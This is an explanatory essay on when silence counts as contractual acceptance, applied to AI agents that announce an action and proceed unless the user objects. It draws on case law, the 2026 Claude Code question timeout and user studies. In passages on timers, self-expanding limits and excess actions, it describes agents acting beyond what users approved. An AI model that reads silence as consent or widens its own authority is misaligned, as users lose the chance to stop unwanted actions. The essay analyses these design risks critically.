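Harold Vogt farmed 70 acres of Bob Madden's land in Idaho in return for a share of the crop. They made a spoken agreement for 1979 and another for 1980. In August and September 1980, Vogt told Madden that he planned to grow pinto beans there the next year. Vogt admitted at trial that Madden never said "Yes, go ahead", but testified that he was "under the impression that we had an agreement". Madden testified that he had told Vogt they were through. That fall, Madden leased the land to someone else.

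The jury awarded Vogt $18,540, of which $16,540 was the profit he expected from 1981. The Idaho Court of Appeals reversed that part of the award. It assumed that the jury had disbelieved Madden and that he had only stayed silent, but it still found no contract. The earlier dealings did not help Vogt because the two men had expressly agreed each time. The 1979 contract had not renewed automatically for 1980, and they had discussed the new season before agreeing on it. This history weakened Vogt's case because it showed that the two men made their agreements expressly, and in 1980 they made no such agreement for 1981.

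In *Klingensmith v. District of Columbia* (District of Columbia Court of Appeals, 1977), a building contractor had fallen out with its plumbing subcontractor over unfinished work and unpaid bills. By then the subcontractor's payments were going to Reliance, an insurer. After a meeting on February 6, 1973, Reliance wrote to the contractor that it understood the contractor's books showed a balance of $8,492.10 owing, and invited comments. The contractor ignored the letter, and Reliance sued 75 days after writing it.

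The trial judge found that nobody had agreed to anything at the meeting, but that past relations between the parties made the contractor's silence an acceptance of the letter. The appeal court disagreed. The letter gave a book balance and listed items still in dispute, so the contractor's silence could hardly settle the whole dispute. The court added that, even for the balance alone, the exception for previous dealings requires that the offeree took a benefit or that the offeror relied on the silence. The work was already finished, so the contractor had no new benefit to take, and Reliance, the offeror, could still bring all its original claims.

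According to *Commercial Letters of Confirmation in International Trade*, when one business writes to another to restate or summarize the terms of a deal, the recipient's silence generally counts as acceptance. Such a letter contains terms that the recipient can accept or reject, whereas Reliance had not even indicated what the contractor would get in return for paying.

The reliance requirement is debatable. Section 69(1)(c) does not mention reliance, and the court took the requirement from a draft of the commentary. In the final version, which the Idaho judges quoted, the cases where silence is acceptance "fall into two main classes", which sounds more like a description than a condition. Reliance is still worth looking for, because an offeror who has not acted on the silence usually loses little if the court finds no contract.

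The Columbia judges contrasted their case with *Brooks Towers* (1972), in which a contractor answered a building owner's requests for extra work on a form that gave the added cost and days. The owner's architect consistently approved or rejected the cost but often did nothing about the days. The contractor relied on this, and the courts treated the architect's silence as agreement to the extra time.

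It helped that the architect plainly had the form in front of him. Suppose the purchasing agent sends a notice that lists both toner and paper, and the manager replies, "Skip the paper." Her reply shows that she read the notice, so her silence about the toner means much more than if she had not replied at all.

### German and French law

Section 362 of the German Commercial Code applies to merchants whose trade involves handling other people's affairs, such as brokers. If someone who already has a business relationship with such a merchant offers him work of that kind, he must answer without undue delay, and his silence counts as acceptance. The same applies if the merchant had offered to do such work for that person, even if they had never dealt with each other.

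German law therefore requires the professional to answer the customer, whereas the toner arrangement requires the customer to answer the service, which goes ahead if she does not. The American decisions mostly put the burden on the professional too. Wilson and the Memphis wholesaler had both sent out salesmen to ask for orders and then said nothing about the orders they got, and Filanto was a manufacturer that had stayed silent about its own sale. The whip company was a buyer, but it was buying materials for its business. An office manager who engages an agent so that she can stop thinking about toner has less reason to expect that she must keep answering messages, so her silence should count as acceptance only if there is a clearer history of dealings.

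The French rule is looser. Article 1120 of the Civil Code makes an exception for "business dealings", as Cartwright, Fauvarque-Cosson and Whittaker translate it in *The Law of Contract, the General Regime of Obligations*, but does not specify how many dealings there must be or how they must have ended. French judges recognized the exception before a 2016 reform added it to the Code. Commentary from the University of Texas School of Law cites judgments in which silence counted as acceptance because of the parties' earlier business relationship, or because both worked in a field where customs gave it that meaning. In another French judgment on the school's site, a landowner argued that he could not have accepted an estimate that he had neither signed nor returned. The court answered that circumstances can still make silence count as acceptance.

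### What separates the cases

The decisions do not support a rule that silence comes to mean yes after a certain number of transactions or days.

| Case | Earlier dealings | Length of silence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hobbs* | Four or five shipments, all paid for | Some months | Jury could find acceptance |
| *Ammons* | Several orders, all shipped within a week | 12 days | Jury to decide |
| *Cole-McIntyre* | Some, number not given | About 60 days | Acceptance |
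| *Filanto* | "Extensive", number not given | Nearly five months | Bound by the arbitration clause |
| *Vogt* | Two express agreements | Until the land went to someone else that fall | No contract |
| *Klingensmith* | One subcontract, in dispute | 75 days | No contract |

Twelve days of silence may have been enough for Ammons, while 75 were not enough for Reliance. Vogt had only two earlier agreements with Madden, but ten more like them would not have helped him, because Madden would have said yes aloud each time. The answers to the following questions explain these results better than the length of the silence or the number of earlier dealings.

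1. How did the silent person respond before? If she used to agree in words, her silence is a change. If she used to agree by saying nothing, it is what one would expect.
2. What happened after her earlier silences? The whip company had taken Hobbs's skins and paid for them, and Wilson had shipped the grocer's orders. Those acts showed what the silence had meant. A silence that led to nothing, or to an argument, gives no such confirmation.
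3. Did the other side rely on the pattern, and could the silent person have known that it would? Chilewich had opened a letter of credit for over $2.5 million, and Filanto knew it. Reliance had done nothing that it could not undo.
4. Has anything broken the pattern? A quarrel can break it, and so can a new price, a different product or a new person in the job. An express instruction matters most. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, express terms prevail over a course of dealing if one cannot reasonably reconcile the two.

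If the manager's settings require her approval for every purchase over $300, her silence on ten orders before she chose that setting does not override it. The Code allows conduct under an agreement to show that a party has waived one of its terms, but copying that rule into software would be dangerous, because an agent could remove the limit by exceeding it often enough.

How she responded before and what happened next are evidence of what she means now. Reliance matters mostly for deciding who should bear the loss once things have gone wrong. A court has to decide that, but an agent that has not yet placed the order can still ask her whether she wants it.

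### Three histories of toner orders

Return to the office. The agent has announced an eleventh order, for $500 of toner, and the objection window has closed without a reply.

Suppose the manager also said nothing about the previous ten orders, and each time she used the toner and paid for it. Hobbs had made about half as many earlier sales, and the buyer paid for those too. The agent can reasonably expect the manager to speak up if this order is different, so it has good grounds for reading her silence as a yes.

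But it matters who used the toner and who paid for it. If the manager's staff loaded the printers and the agent charged a stored card, she may have had no part in any of it, and the record shows only that the agent has bought toner ten times. An agent that learned from such a record could count its own unnoticed orders as evidence that silence means yes, and place each new order with more confidence. Designers can prevent this by adopting the conditions for a course of performance and counting only the orders that she knew about and had a chance to stop. An invoice that she approved herself shows that she knew about the purchase, but an automatic charge does not, and neither shows that she saw the notice beforehand.

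The record is also evidence only about similar transactions. Hobbs could expect the whip company to take eelskins over 22 inches long, but not whatever he chose to send. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's comments, if a trade custom clearly exists but its exact extent is unsettled, the person relying on it gets at least "the minimum variation demonstrated". By analogy, if the ten orders cost between $150 and $450, they are good evidence about another order in that range, weaker evidence about a $500 order, and no evidence about a $4,000 printer.

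Even with a record this good, the agent is not quite in Hobbs's position. The whip company kept goods that had already arrived, but the manager is silent before the agent has ordered anything, so she has nothing to keep. The agent also has little to lose by checking. While Ammons waited for an answer, he may have lost the chance to buy his shortening elsewhere at the old price. If the agent sends a reminder instead of an order, the toner may come a day later. So it makes sense to treat the ten purchases as evidence of what the manager wants, not as something that obliges her to answer.

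Now suppose that she said nothing about any of the ten orders but sent six of them back. If the agent's log records only whether she objected in time, this history looks the same as the last one, but the returns make it very different. The four orders she kept may match the number in Hobbs's record, but his record had no returns. Her silence preceded more unwanted orders than wanted ones, so it can't establish a common understanding that silence means yes.

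She may be treating the deliveries as goods on approval, which the buyer tries before deciding. Williston explains that in such a sale the buyer agrees to buy the goods by keeping them beyond a reasonable time. If so, she decides after the box arrives, and her silence beforehand means only that she will look at it. An agent that took this silence as a yes would be treating her as having agreed to buy before she had decided.

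The reasons for the returns and their timing also matter. If the supplier sent the wrong cartridge six times, she may have wanted toner on all ten occasions. If she returned the first six orders because they were too expensive and kept the next four after the agent found a cheaper brand, a new pattern may have started with the seventh order. If she kept the first four and returned the last six, any earlier pattern has ended. A designer who wants to use the history therefore needs to record what happened to each order and why.

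Finally, suppose that she answered each of the ten earlier notices with a yes. Although she has approved everything so far, she is in Madden's position, because she always agreed in words and this time she has said nothing.

Her approvals count against reading the silence as a yes because they show that she says so when she agrees. She has done this all ten times, so it is less likely that she agreed this time and saw no need to reply. Her record does much less to rule out that she missed the message or spent the afternoon counting supplies.

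The user's ten approvals are strong evidence that she likes having toner and would approve an eleventh order. Vogt could likewise have predicted Madden's agreement, since Madden had agreed two years running. But predicting that someone would agree is not the same as having their agreement, and the prediction may be wrong on exactly the occasion when they do not answer as usual. The user is also very easy to ask, since she has answered every time.

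The evidence against the agent is even stronger if the ten orders went through an approval gate. She has then learned that nothing happens until she says yes, so she can put off an order by not answering the message. The Arkansas Supreme Court dealt with a similar expectation in *Ferguson v. West Coast Shingle Company* (1910). Sellers in the trade customarily accepted orders by telegram, and a buyer who had heard nothing for four days could treat his order as not accepted.

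After ten approvals in a row, a designer might well conclude that asking has become a formality and move the manager to notify-then-act. Her silence would then let an order through instead of holding it back, and she might not know that anything had changed. Her approvals are a good reason to ask whether she wants the agent to stop waiting for her, but she would have to say yes before it did.

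## Getting agreement in advance that silence will count

If the agent asks the manager who approved ten orders whether it may stop waiting for her replies, and she says yes, she has agreed that her silence will count as approval. The uncle in *Felthouse v Bindley* could not make that decision for his nephew by sending him a letter. Courts will often respect such an arrangement, but it matters a great deal who wrote it and how much it covers.

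### An invitation to stay silent

The weakest advance arrangement is the exception for invited silence in section 69(1)(b) of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, because only the offeror has said that silence will count as acceptance. The offeree is bound only if she stays silent intending to accept, so if she forgets the offer, she owes nothing.

Williston defended this exception against the objection that doing nothing is too little to count as accepting. He replied that people already accept some offers by doing nothing. For example, a man might promise a creditor $500 if she does not sue his brother for six months. She accepts by not suing, and her inaction is also what he gets in return for his promise. Williston argued that a person can refrain from speaking just as she can refrain from suing. In either case, she can still show that she did nothing for some other reason.

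Six months without a lawsuit benefit the brother directly, which weakens the comparison. An hour without a reply gives an offeror only weak evidence of agreement.

Williston also suggested, more tentatively, a rule that favors the offeror. If someone knows that any reasonable person would take her silence as a yes, perhaps she should not be able to deny later that she agreed, even if she did nothing to create the misunderstanding, because she could have prevented the harm by speaking up. If courts applied this rule broadly, anyone who read an offer like the uncle's would have to answer it. But Williston limited the rule to silence that a reasonable person would "necessarily" read as assent, and a sentence in the offeror's own letter should not be enough to meet that standard.

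Section 69(1)(b) is not much use to a purchasing agent. A court can hear the manager's evidence about what she meant by staying silent, but the agent has to decide at three o'clock whether to place the order. It needs an arrangement that does not depend on her intention.

### When the silent person has promised to speak

In *Re Selectmove*, an English appeal reported in 1995, a company had fallen behind with its payroll taxes. In July 1991 its managing director offered to pay future taxes on time and clear the arrears at £1,000 a month from February 1992. The tax collector said he needed his superiors' approval and would contact the company if the proposal was unacceptable. The company heard nothing until October, when the Inland Revenue demanded the arrears in full. The company argued that the Revenue had accepted its proposal by staying silent.

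Peter Gibson LJ saw no reason in principle why silence could not be acceptance if the offeree himself indicates that an offer will count as accepted unless he objects by an ascertainable time. The judge described such an offeree as "undertaking to speak" if he does not want the deal. The usual objection to making people reply to offers does not apply here, because the offeree chose to take on that duty.

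The company still lost. The collector had no authority to bind the Revenue to the deal, and the company had given nothing that English law recognized in return for the extra time. The decision therefore did not depend on the remark about silence, and later courts do not have to follow it. But the remark seems right, and the collector's lack of authority is also relevant to AI agents. If a trainee sets up the purchasing agent and tells it to treat silence as approval for orders up to $5,000, that instruction covers only orders the trainee has the power to approve.

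American law reaches a similar result. Under comment d to section 69, an explicit statement by the offeree can give the offeror reason to understand silence as acceptance. If her statement also makes it reasonable to expect her to speak up, section 69(1)(c) applies, and her private intention no longer determines whether she has accepted.

Agreeing in advance changes who bears the risk of a missed message. Suppose the manager agrees in January that a full working day without a reply means yes. In March she takes a week off and forgets to tell the agent. It announces an order on Monday, gets no reply, and places the order on Tuesday. Without the January agreement, her silence would not show that she had accepted the order. With it, she has a much weaker complaint, because she had promised to reply within a day if she objected and didn't say she would be away. It is therefore important that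 she understood what she was promising.

Mrs Rust, who stayed silent for seven months in *Rust v Abbey Life*, had started the process but had not promised to speak. She applied and paid for property bonds, a type of policy linked to property values, and later asked for her money back, arguing that she had no contract. The Court of Appeal held mainly that her application was an offer, which the company had accepted. It relied on her silence only as a fallback, in case the policy was a fresh offer. She had asked for the policy, so she knew why it had arrived.

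The office equivalent is a manager who types, "Find us toner for under $500 and get it ordered this week." The agent replies with a brand, a price and the time it will place the order. Because she asked for the order, her silence is much better evidence of agreement than it would be if the agent had proposed the order unprompted. But it is evidence only about what she asked for. If the agent replies that a new printer would be better value, that is a new proposal, and she has not promised to answer it.

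### When the company writes the agreement

Few office managers will draft an agreement about silence. More likely, the agent's maker will put a sentence about it in its terms of service, and the manager will click a button to accept all the terms.

A deemed-consent clause is a contract term that counts a party's failure to object by a set date as agreement. Banks have long used these clauses to change their terms because collecting a signature from every customer is slow and many customers do not answer letters.

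Section 308 no. 5 of the German Civil Code makes these clauses invalid in standard terms unless the customer has a reasonable period to make an express declaration and the company undertakes to draw her attention specifically, when that period starts, to what her conduct will mean. The section protects consumers directly, and German courts can reject similar clauses in business contracts under a general fairness test.

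The second condition means that one agreement at the start is not enough. A customer who accepted 20 pages of terms two years ago will not remember the clause about silence, so the company has to remind her each time it relies on that clause. "Toner order scheduled for 3 p.m." would not be an adequate warning, because the manager could easily take it for a status update if it doesn't mention that the order will go ahead unless she objects.

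On April 27, 2021, in case XI ZR 26/20, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided whether a clause treating silence as agreement could be invalid even with a long notice period and a warning. Postbank's terms allowed it to propose changes at least two months before they took effect. Customers who had not refused by then counted as agreeing, and the bank promised to tell them this in each proposal. A consumer association sued, and the lower courts sided with the bank.

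The Federal Court of Justice sided with the association, mainly because the clause put no real limit on what the bank could change. Postbank could use it to rewrite the basic bargain, including what customers paid and what they got in return. The court held that changes that large require an amending contract, which customers have to actually agree to.

Banks then argued that customers had accepted the new fees by continuing to use their accounts, but the same court rejected this in November 2024. People keep using an account to pay the rent and receive a salary, so continued use is weak evidence that they accept a fee. Similarly, the manager's staff may load the toner into the printer because it is there.

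European payment law seems more permissive about deemed consent. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a provider must propose changes to a customer's ongoing contract at least two months before they apply. The provider and customer can agree that silence until then will count as acceptance, and the customer can end the contract free of charge before the change takes effect. In *DenizBank* (C-287/19), decided in November 2020, an Austrian consumer association challenged a bank's use of this procedure. The EU Court of Justice held that the directive regulates the information a provider must give and does not itself restrict which terms can change this way or which customers can agree to it. But a national court can still strike down such a clause in a consumer contract as unfair, as the German court did five months later.

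The two-month rule still applies in 2026. EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on replacement legislation in November 2025, but providers will have a transition period before it applies. The European Commission's original proposal for that legislation also kept the two months.

The bank cases suggest that a long period for objecting cannot fix an agreement that covers too much. An agent's maker might write that the user approves "any action to which she does not object within the stated time". Extending that time from an hour to a week would help her catch more mistakes, but she would still have agreed to an unlimited range of actions.

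EU data protection law is stricter. Under recital 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity are not consent. Consent must be specific and given by a clear affirmative act. An advance agreement that silence will count does not meet this requirement, because a person cannot specifically consent to a use of personal data that the agent has not yet proposed.

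Suppose the purchasing agent wants to give a supplier the home addresses of staff who work remotely. If the office relies on consent, silence during an objection window does not count, and the manager cannot consent for her staff. The office may not need consent, since the GDPR recognizes five other grounds for using personal data. So recital 32 does not prohibit notify-then-act altogether, but the agent has to wait for a yes wherever the law requires consent in this sense.

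### The 60-second timer in Claude Code

In July 2026 many programmers discovered that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had suddenly stopped waiting for them to answer its questions. The agent can interrupt a job to ask the user a multiple-choice question through a tool called AskUserQuestion.

Version 2.1.198 of Claude Code, released on July 1, continued after 60 seconds without an answer. nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026) summarizes the developer Olaf Alders's analysis of the program's code. He found that the countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds, so for the first 40 seconds users couldn't see that the question would time out. None of the 30 entries in the version's changelog mentioned the timer. nocode.tech promotes a competing way to build software, so its broader complaints about the industry deserve some skepticism, but an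 Anthropic engineer later confirmed that the changelog should have included the change.

On July 2 a user, Aleksey Nogin, filed a complaint on GitHub that attracted 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) describes how its developer author stopped briefly to think about a question three times, and each time looked back to find Claude Code already at work on an answer. The timer was meant for people who had left their desks, but it could not distinguish them from people who were still deciding.

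That post is dated July 9, when Anthropic had already changed the default, so the developer was presumably running an older version. Anthropic made the change in version 2.1.200, which came out about two days after Nogin's complaint. According to the release note, question dialogs no longer continue by default. Users can now opt into a timeout of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes.

Thariq, the engineer responsible, explained on the forum Hacker News that the timer was meant to help users who had told him that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. Another commenter described leaving Claude Code with what should have been hours of work and returning to find that it had stopped early on to ask something. Colleagues at Anthropic had liked the timer, but Thariq agreed that it should have been opt-in and in the changelog, and he apologized. He added that he had not really intended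 the questions as a safety gate, but realized that they had become one for some users.

This last point explains much of the anger. Users had learned from earlier versions that Claude Code would not proceed without an answer, just as the manager would learn from ten orders through an approval gate. Anthropic then made their silence count as approval and did not tell them.

People disagreed about what the timer did with an unanswered question. Many users thought it picked an option for them. Tsukuboshi's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting* (2026) described it as adopting whichever option was selected at that moment. Anthropic's settings documentation, which covers version 2.1.200 onward, supports a narrower claim, that the dialog continues with whatever options the user has "already selected". Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) adds that if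 the user has chosen nothing, the dialog continues with no selection rather than falling back on the option marked "Recommended".

The timer passes on any choices the user has made but does not make any for her. If she has made none, the model has to proceed without an answer. The best evidence for version 2.1.198 is a message that nocode.tech quotes from the code, which told the model that the user might be away and to "Proceed using your best judgment". If a user had answered part of a question and then stepped away, the timer would have sent her partial answers and the model would have guessed the rest.

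Neither outcome means that the user agreed. She may have selected an option while still thinking it over. And an instruction to use its best judgment has the model substitute its own judgment for hers on a question it had asked her to decide.

The timer did not approve actions, despite nocode.tech's title. Claude Code still waited for users to answer tool permission prompts and requests to approve a plan. But some users had turned off permission prompts or allowed deployment commands in advance. If Claude Code asked one of them whether to deploy to a test system or the live one, that question might be the last check before the deployment affected customers.

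Anthropic has since restricted who can turn the timer on. Claude Code reads the setting only from the user's own settings, not from project files, so a colleague who shares a project cannot decide what the user's silence means. When another program runs the session, Claude Code now refuses an answer from that program if it sets an undocumented timeout field, according to a November 2026 changelog entry (Anthropic, 2026). Cursor went further and removed the timer from its questions, according to a reply in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* (2026).

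A user who chooses "5m" has agreed to something, which is a big improvement over July 1, but only to a length of time. Five minutes of silence has the same effect whether Claude Code is asking what to name a variable or which database to empty.

### Most people would rather decide later

A designer could fix this by letting users set different rules for different kinds of action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how people use such rules.

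The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant attempted 11 actions that the assigned tasks required and seven that went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

Yan compared three designs. The first group approved or denied all 18 actions. For the second, a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up travel times, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

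The 35 rule writers produced 140 rules, and 114 of them were "ask". Sixteen people chose "ask" for everything. Only 26 rules settled anything in advance, 10 by allowing a category and 16 by prohibiting one.

| Group | Prompts per person | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model chose what to ask | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
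| Wrote rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The participants who wrote rules blocked the fewest excess actions. Of the 148 that went through, 15 ran under an "allow" rule, and the participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

Selection can't fully explain this. The most cautious people may have chosen "never", leaving the prompts to people who were readier to say yes. But even counting every automatic block as a refusal, 148 of 245 excess actions went through, or about 60%, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. People who had written rules may have assumed that anything still reaching them had passed some sort of check, but this is a guess, as Yan did not collect participants' reasons.

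The study has other limits. It took about 11 minutes, and nobody could lose real money or messages. Yan assigned all of the last recruits to the rule-writing group, although the result was similar among earlier recruits. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from the group that approved everything remained statistically reliable, but the difference from the model-screened group did not.

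In Yan's experiment, people rarely committed themselves in advance when they had an easy way not to. The experiment cannot show how well notify-then-act works, because nobody's silence counted as a yes. Someone who chooses "ask" keeps the decision for herself. If a designer later puts a timer on those prompts and lets the action go ahead when it runs out, the designer has replaced her rule with nearly the opposite one. That change would have affected 114 of the 140 rules in the study.

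People chose "ask" partly because the categories were broad. "Spend money" covered both the $35 airport ride that participants needed and the lounge pass that they had not requested, so choosing "never" would have blocked both. But 23 of the 35 rule writers also chose "ask" for private information, even though every action in that category of the simulation was excessive. They did not know which actions would come up, so it was sensible to wait and see.

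Yan suggests that software could look for a pattern in repeated answers and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one particular person. For reversible actions, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This is notify-then-act, and it should be a separate choice with a plain label, such as "Tell me first, then go ahead unless I object", so that users who want the agent to wait can keep "ask".

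### What the manager should agree to

After ten approvals, the office agent could reasonably propose a narrower rule of this kind. A bare "yes, that's fine" would leave too much open. Something like this would be better:

> Until December 31, you may reorder toner and paper from our current suppliers, up to $500 an order and $1,000 a month. Before each order, tell me in the office chat and give me four working hours to object there. If I don't object, place the order. I can end this at any time by replying "ask me first".

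It is short enough to read, and the manager can tell what she is giving up.

The agreement should describe the acts it covers clearly enough for both sides to recognize an ordinary case. Toner from the usual supplier is covered, and a printer is not, even if it costs $499. The monthly limit matters because 30 orders could each be reasonable while their total was excessive. The designer also has to exclude changes to the agreement itself. If the agent could announce that its limit will rise to $5,000 unless the user objects, she would have agreed in advance to any limit it might propose, which is the problem the German court found in Postbank's terms.

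The agreement should set how long the manager has to object, and Peter Gibson LJ's "ascertainable time" is a good minimum. "Four working hours" is better than "soon", provided the agreement also says when the four hours start and what counts as a working hour. Otherwise, a manager who is sent a notice at 4:30 on a Friday may not know whether she has until Friday night or Monday afternoon. Each notice should therefore give the date and time of the deadline. It should also repeat that the order will go ahead if she does not answer, as section 308 no. 5 would require of a bank.

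A user's promise to speak up if she objects covers only the messages she expects to receive. If she agreed to watch the office chat and the agent emails her instead, her silence means no more than it did before the agreement. She should also be able to object in the same channel where she gets the notice, without having to find a cancel button in another program.

The agreement should expire, because people forget what they agreed to and change jobs. If a new manager takes over in September, she hasn't agreed to anything, so the agreement should end when the previous manager leaves, even if the agent's settings stay the same. It should also end on a fixed date unless the manager explicitly renews it. If silence could renew it, the agreement would soon rest on a decision that nobody remembered making.

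**Withdrawal.** The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. The rule doesn't govern toner orders, but it is worth following here. The manager agreed in a single message and should be able to stop in a single message, without searching through settings. "Skip the paper this time" cancels one order and leaves the agreement in place, although if she objects to three orders in a row, the agent should ask whether she still wants it. "Ask me first" ends the agreement at once, including for orders already announced but not yet placed. If she sends it at two o'clock, an order announced for three has to wait for her approval.

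## Choosing between asking first, announcing and reporting afterwards

The manager's agreement covers toner and paper up to $500 an order. The agent will eventually need to do something the agreement doesn't cover, such as deleting old files or emailing a client. Its designer must decide whether it should ask first, announce the action and wait for an objection, or act and report afterwards. Engineers faced this choice long before AI agents existed, mostly with machines that one person had to supervise.

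### The 1978 scale

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It includes a ten-level scale of how much of a job the computer takes over. At level 1, the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers options or recommends one, but the human still decides. The three designs discussed here are levels 5 to 7.

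| Level | What the computer does | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Carries out its choice if the human approves | Approval gate |
| 6 | Tells the human what it will do, then does it unless the human stops it | Notify-then-act |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the human afterwards | Report afterwards |

Above level 7 the human finds out less and less. At level 8, for example, the computer reports only if the human asks.

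Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) but changed level 6. The 1978 version required the computer to tell the human in plenty of time to stop the action, while the 2000 version gives the human only a restricted time to veto it. A 15-second countdown fits the newer wording, but it does not give plenty of time to a user who is away from the screen. A five-level scale in *A Glance into the Future of Human Computer Interactions* (2011) is more explicit about silence. The user has a fixed period to veto the system's choice, which stands if she does nothing.

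The 2000 paper also divides a job into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level of automation for each stage. The purchasing agent could check the stock, compare prices and pick a brand without involving the manager, but need her approval to place the order.

### Management by consent and management by exception

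Aviation researchers call level 5 "management by consent" because the automation acts only if the operator agrees. They call level 6 "management by exception" because the automation acts unless the operator objects.

Olson and Sarter surveyed airline pilots about management by consent and management by exception in *Automation Management Strategies* (2000). The pilots generally preferred management by consent, but they were more willing to accept management by exception when they were busy or short of time and the task was not critical.

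The same researchers tested how well consent works in *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001). Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots could have refused, but they often failed to notice the problem, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead. They were most likely to miss a problem when the automation did more than they expected.

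The office equivalent is a manager who approves "Toner, $480" without noticing that the agent has also signed up for monthly deliveries. She has agreed to the purchase but not to the subscription. The experiment shows that an approval gate protects people only if they understand what they are approving. It did not include management by exception, so it can't show which approach is safer.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper directly compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002). Twelve participants supervised one, two or four simulated drones in a task that involved finding targets. The computer's advice was always correct for some participants and correct 95% of the time for others, and none of them knew beforehand which they would get.

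Consent clearly performed better than both exception and manual control in some respects. The results for workload, awareness of the situation and trust were more mixed and depended on the number of drones and the quality of the advice.

Twelve people are too few to settle the matter, and the drone operators, unlike office managers, were sitting at the controls. Asking takes a few seconds when the operator is present but may hold up the job for an hour when she is at lunch. However, a chance to veto is also worth much less while she is away, because she is not there to use it. The experiment therefore supports asking first when someone is watching, but provides little evidence about what to do when nobody is.

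### Where to put the check in a longer job

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied how often an agent should stop for confirmation during a multi-step job. They first watched eight people use existing agents for tasks such as booking travel and filling a shopping cart. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, they usually had to search the steps from the beginning for the first mistake, correct it, and wait while the agent redid everything from there.

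The researchers built a model that chooses the checkpoints with the lowest expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed the work up to step *i* and will next check it after step *j*. The expected time to finish the job is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* × *R*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *F*(*m*) + *A*(*m*) + *R*(*m* − 1)]

- *C* is the time the user needs to check the work at step *j*.
- *P* is the chance that every step since the last check is correct, and *R*(*j*) is the expected time for the rest of the job if the remaining checkpoints are the best ones.
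- *Q*(*m*) is the chance that the first mistake is at step *m*. The sum covers each step where it could be.
- *D*(*m*) is the time to find that mistake, *F*(*m*) the time to explain the correction, and *A*(*m*) the time the agent needs to redo the work.

Every check takes time *C*. Skipping one saves that time, but if the agent has made a mistake, the user has more steps to search and the agent has more to redo. In the researchers' five-step example, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right and an 85% to 90% chance on each of the others. Under the model, once the user has confirmed step 1, she checks steps 2 and 3, then lets the agent work alone until step 5.

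The researchers tested the model on 48 participants, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The checkpoints saved about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints.

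All the trials in this comparison contained a mistake, so the saving would be smaller with an agent that rarely makes one. The model accounts for this by having the agent ask less often as it becomes more accurate. But the model counts only time, which is a bigger problem for purchasing. It assumes the agent can redo a wrong step in a shopping task in 20 seconds. That is true if the agent has put the wrong toner in the basket, but not if it has already ordered it. Zhou and colleagues recognize this and suggest studying mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

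For the office, this suggests that the agent should fill the basket without interruption and make any check with the manager just before it submits the order. The study doesn't show what the agent should do if the manager ignores that check, because participants had to answer before the agent could continue.

### What software practitioners allow

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who used AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered detailed questions about permissions.

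Nearly all of them, 98.1%, were more willing to let an agent read something than to grant other kinds of access, and 81.3% were more willing to give permission when it had clear limits. But 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files, and 23.4% said they would never allow deletion. More than half, 58.9%, ruled out access to email or other personal information.

Besides the kind of action, practitioners considered whether it fitted the task and whether they could recover from it. One interviewee, who was wary of deletion, kept backups and used version control, which stores earlier versions of files. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests show whether the user can undo the action, and how.

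Salerno and colleagues' results also give a reason not to ask about everything. Only 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the true figures for carelessness may be higher. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of what users want, since tired or hurried people may just click "allow".

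*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI in cybersecurity, similarly argues that people who have to approve too many requests will catch fewer problems than people who check a sample of the work of an agent with firm limits. If the purchasing agent asks about every $12 box of envelopes, the manager may approve a $4,000 printer just as quickly. An approval gate works better when designers save it for decisions that need it.

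### What current products do when nobody answers

Makers of AI agents have chosen different timeout rules, sometimes within the same product.

| Product | What needs an answer | If the user does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jules | A plan | Approves it when a timer runs out, if the user has navigated away |
| Devin | A plan | Proceeds after 30 seconds by default |
| Codex | A question | May settle it automatically, if the question carries a time limit |
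| Codex | Permission to run a command or change a file | Needs an explicit decision |
| Cursor | A request to switch into planning mode | Can treat it as rejected after 15 seconds |
| Claude Code | A question | Waits, unless the user has turned on a timeout |

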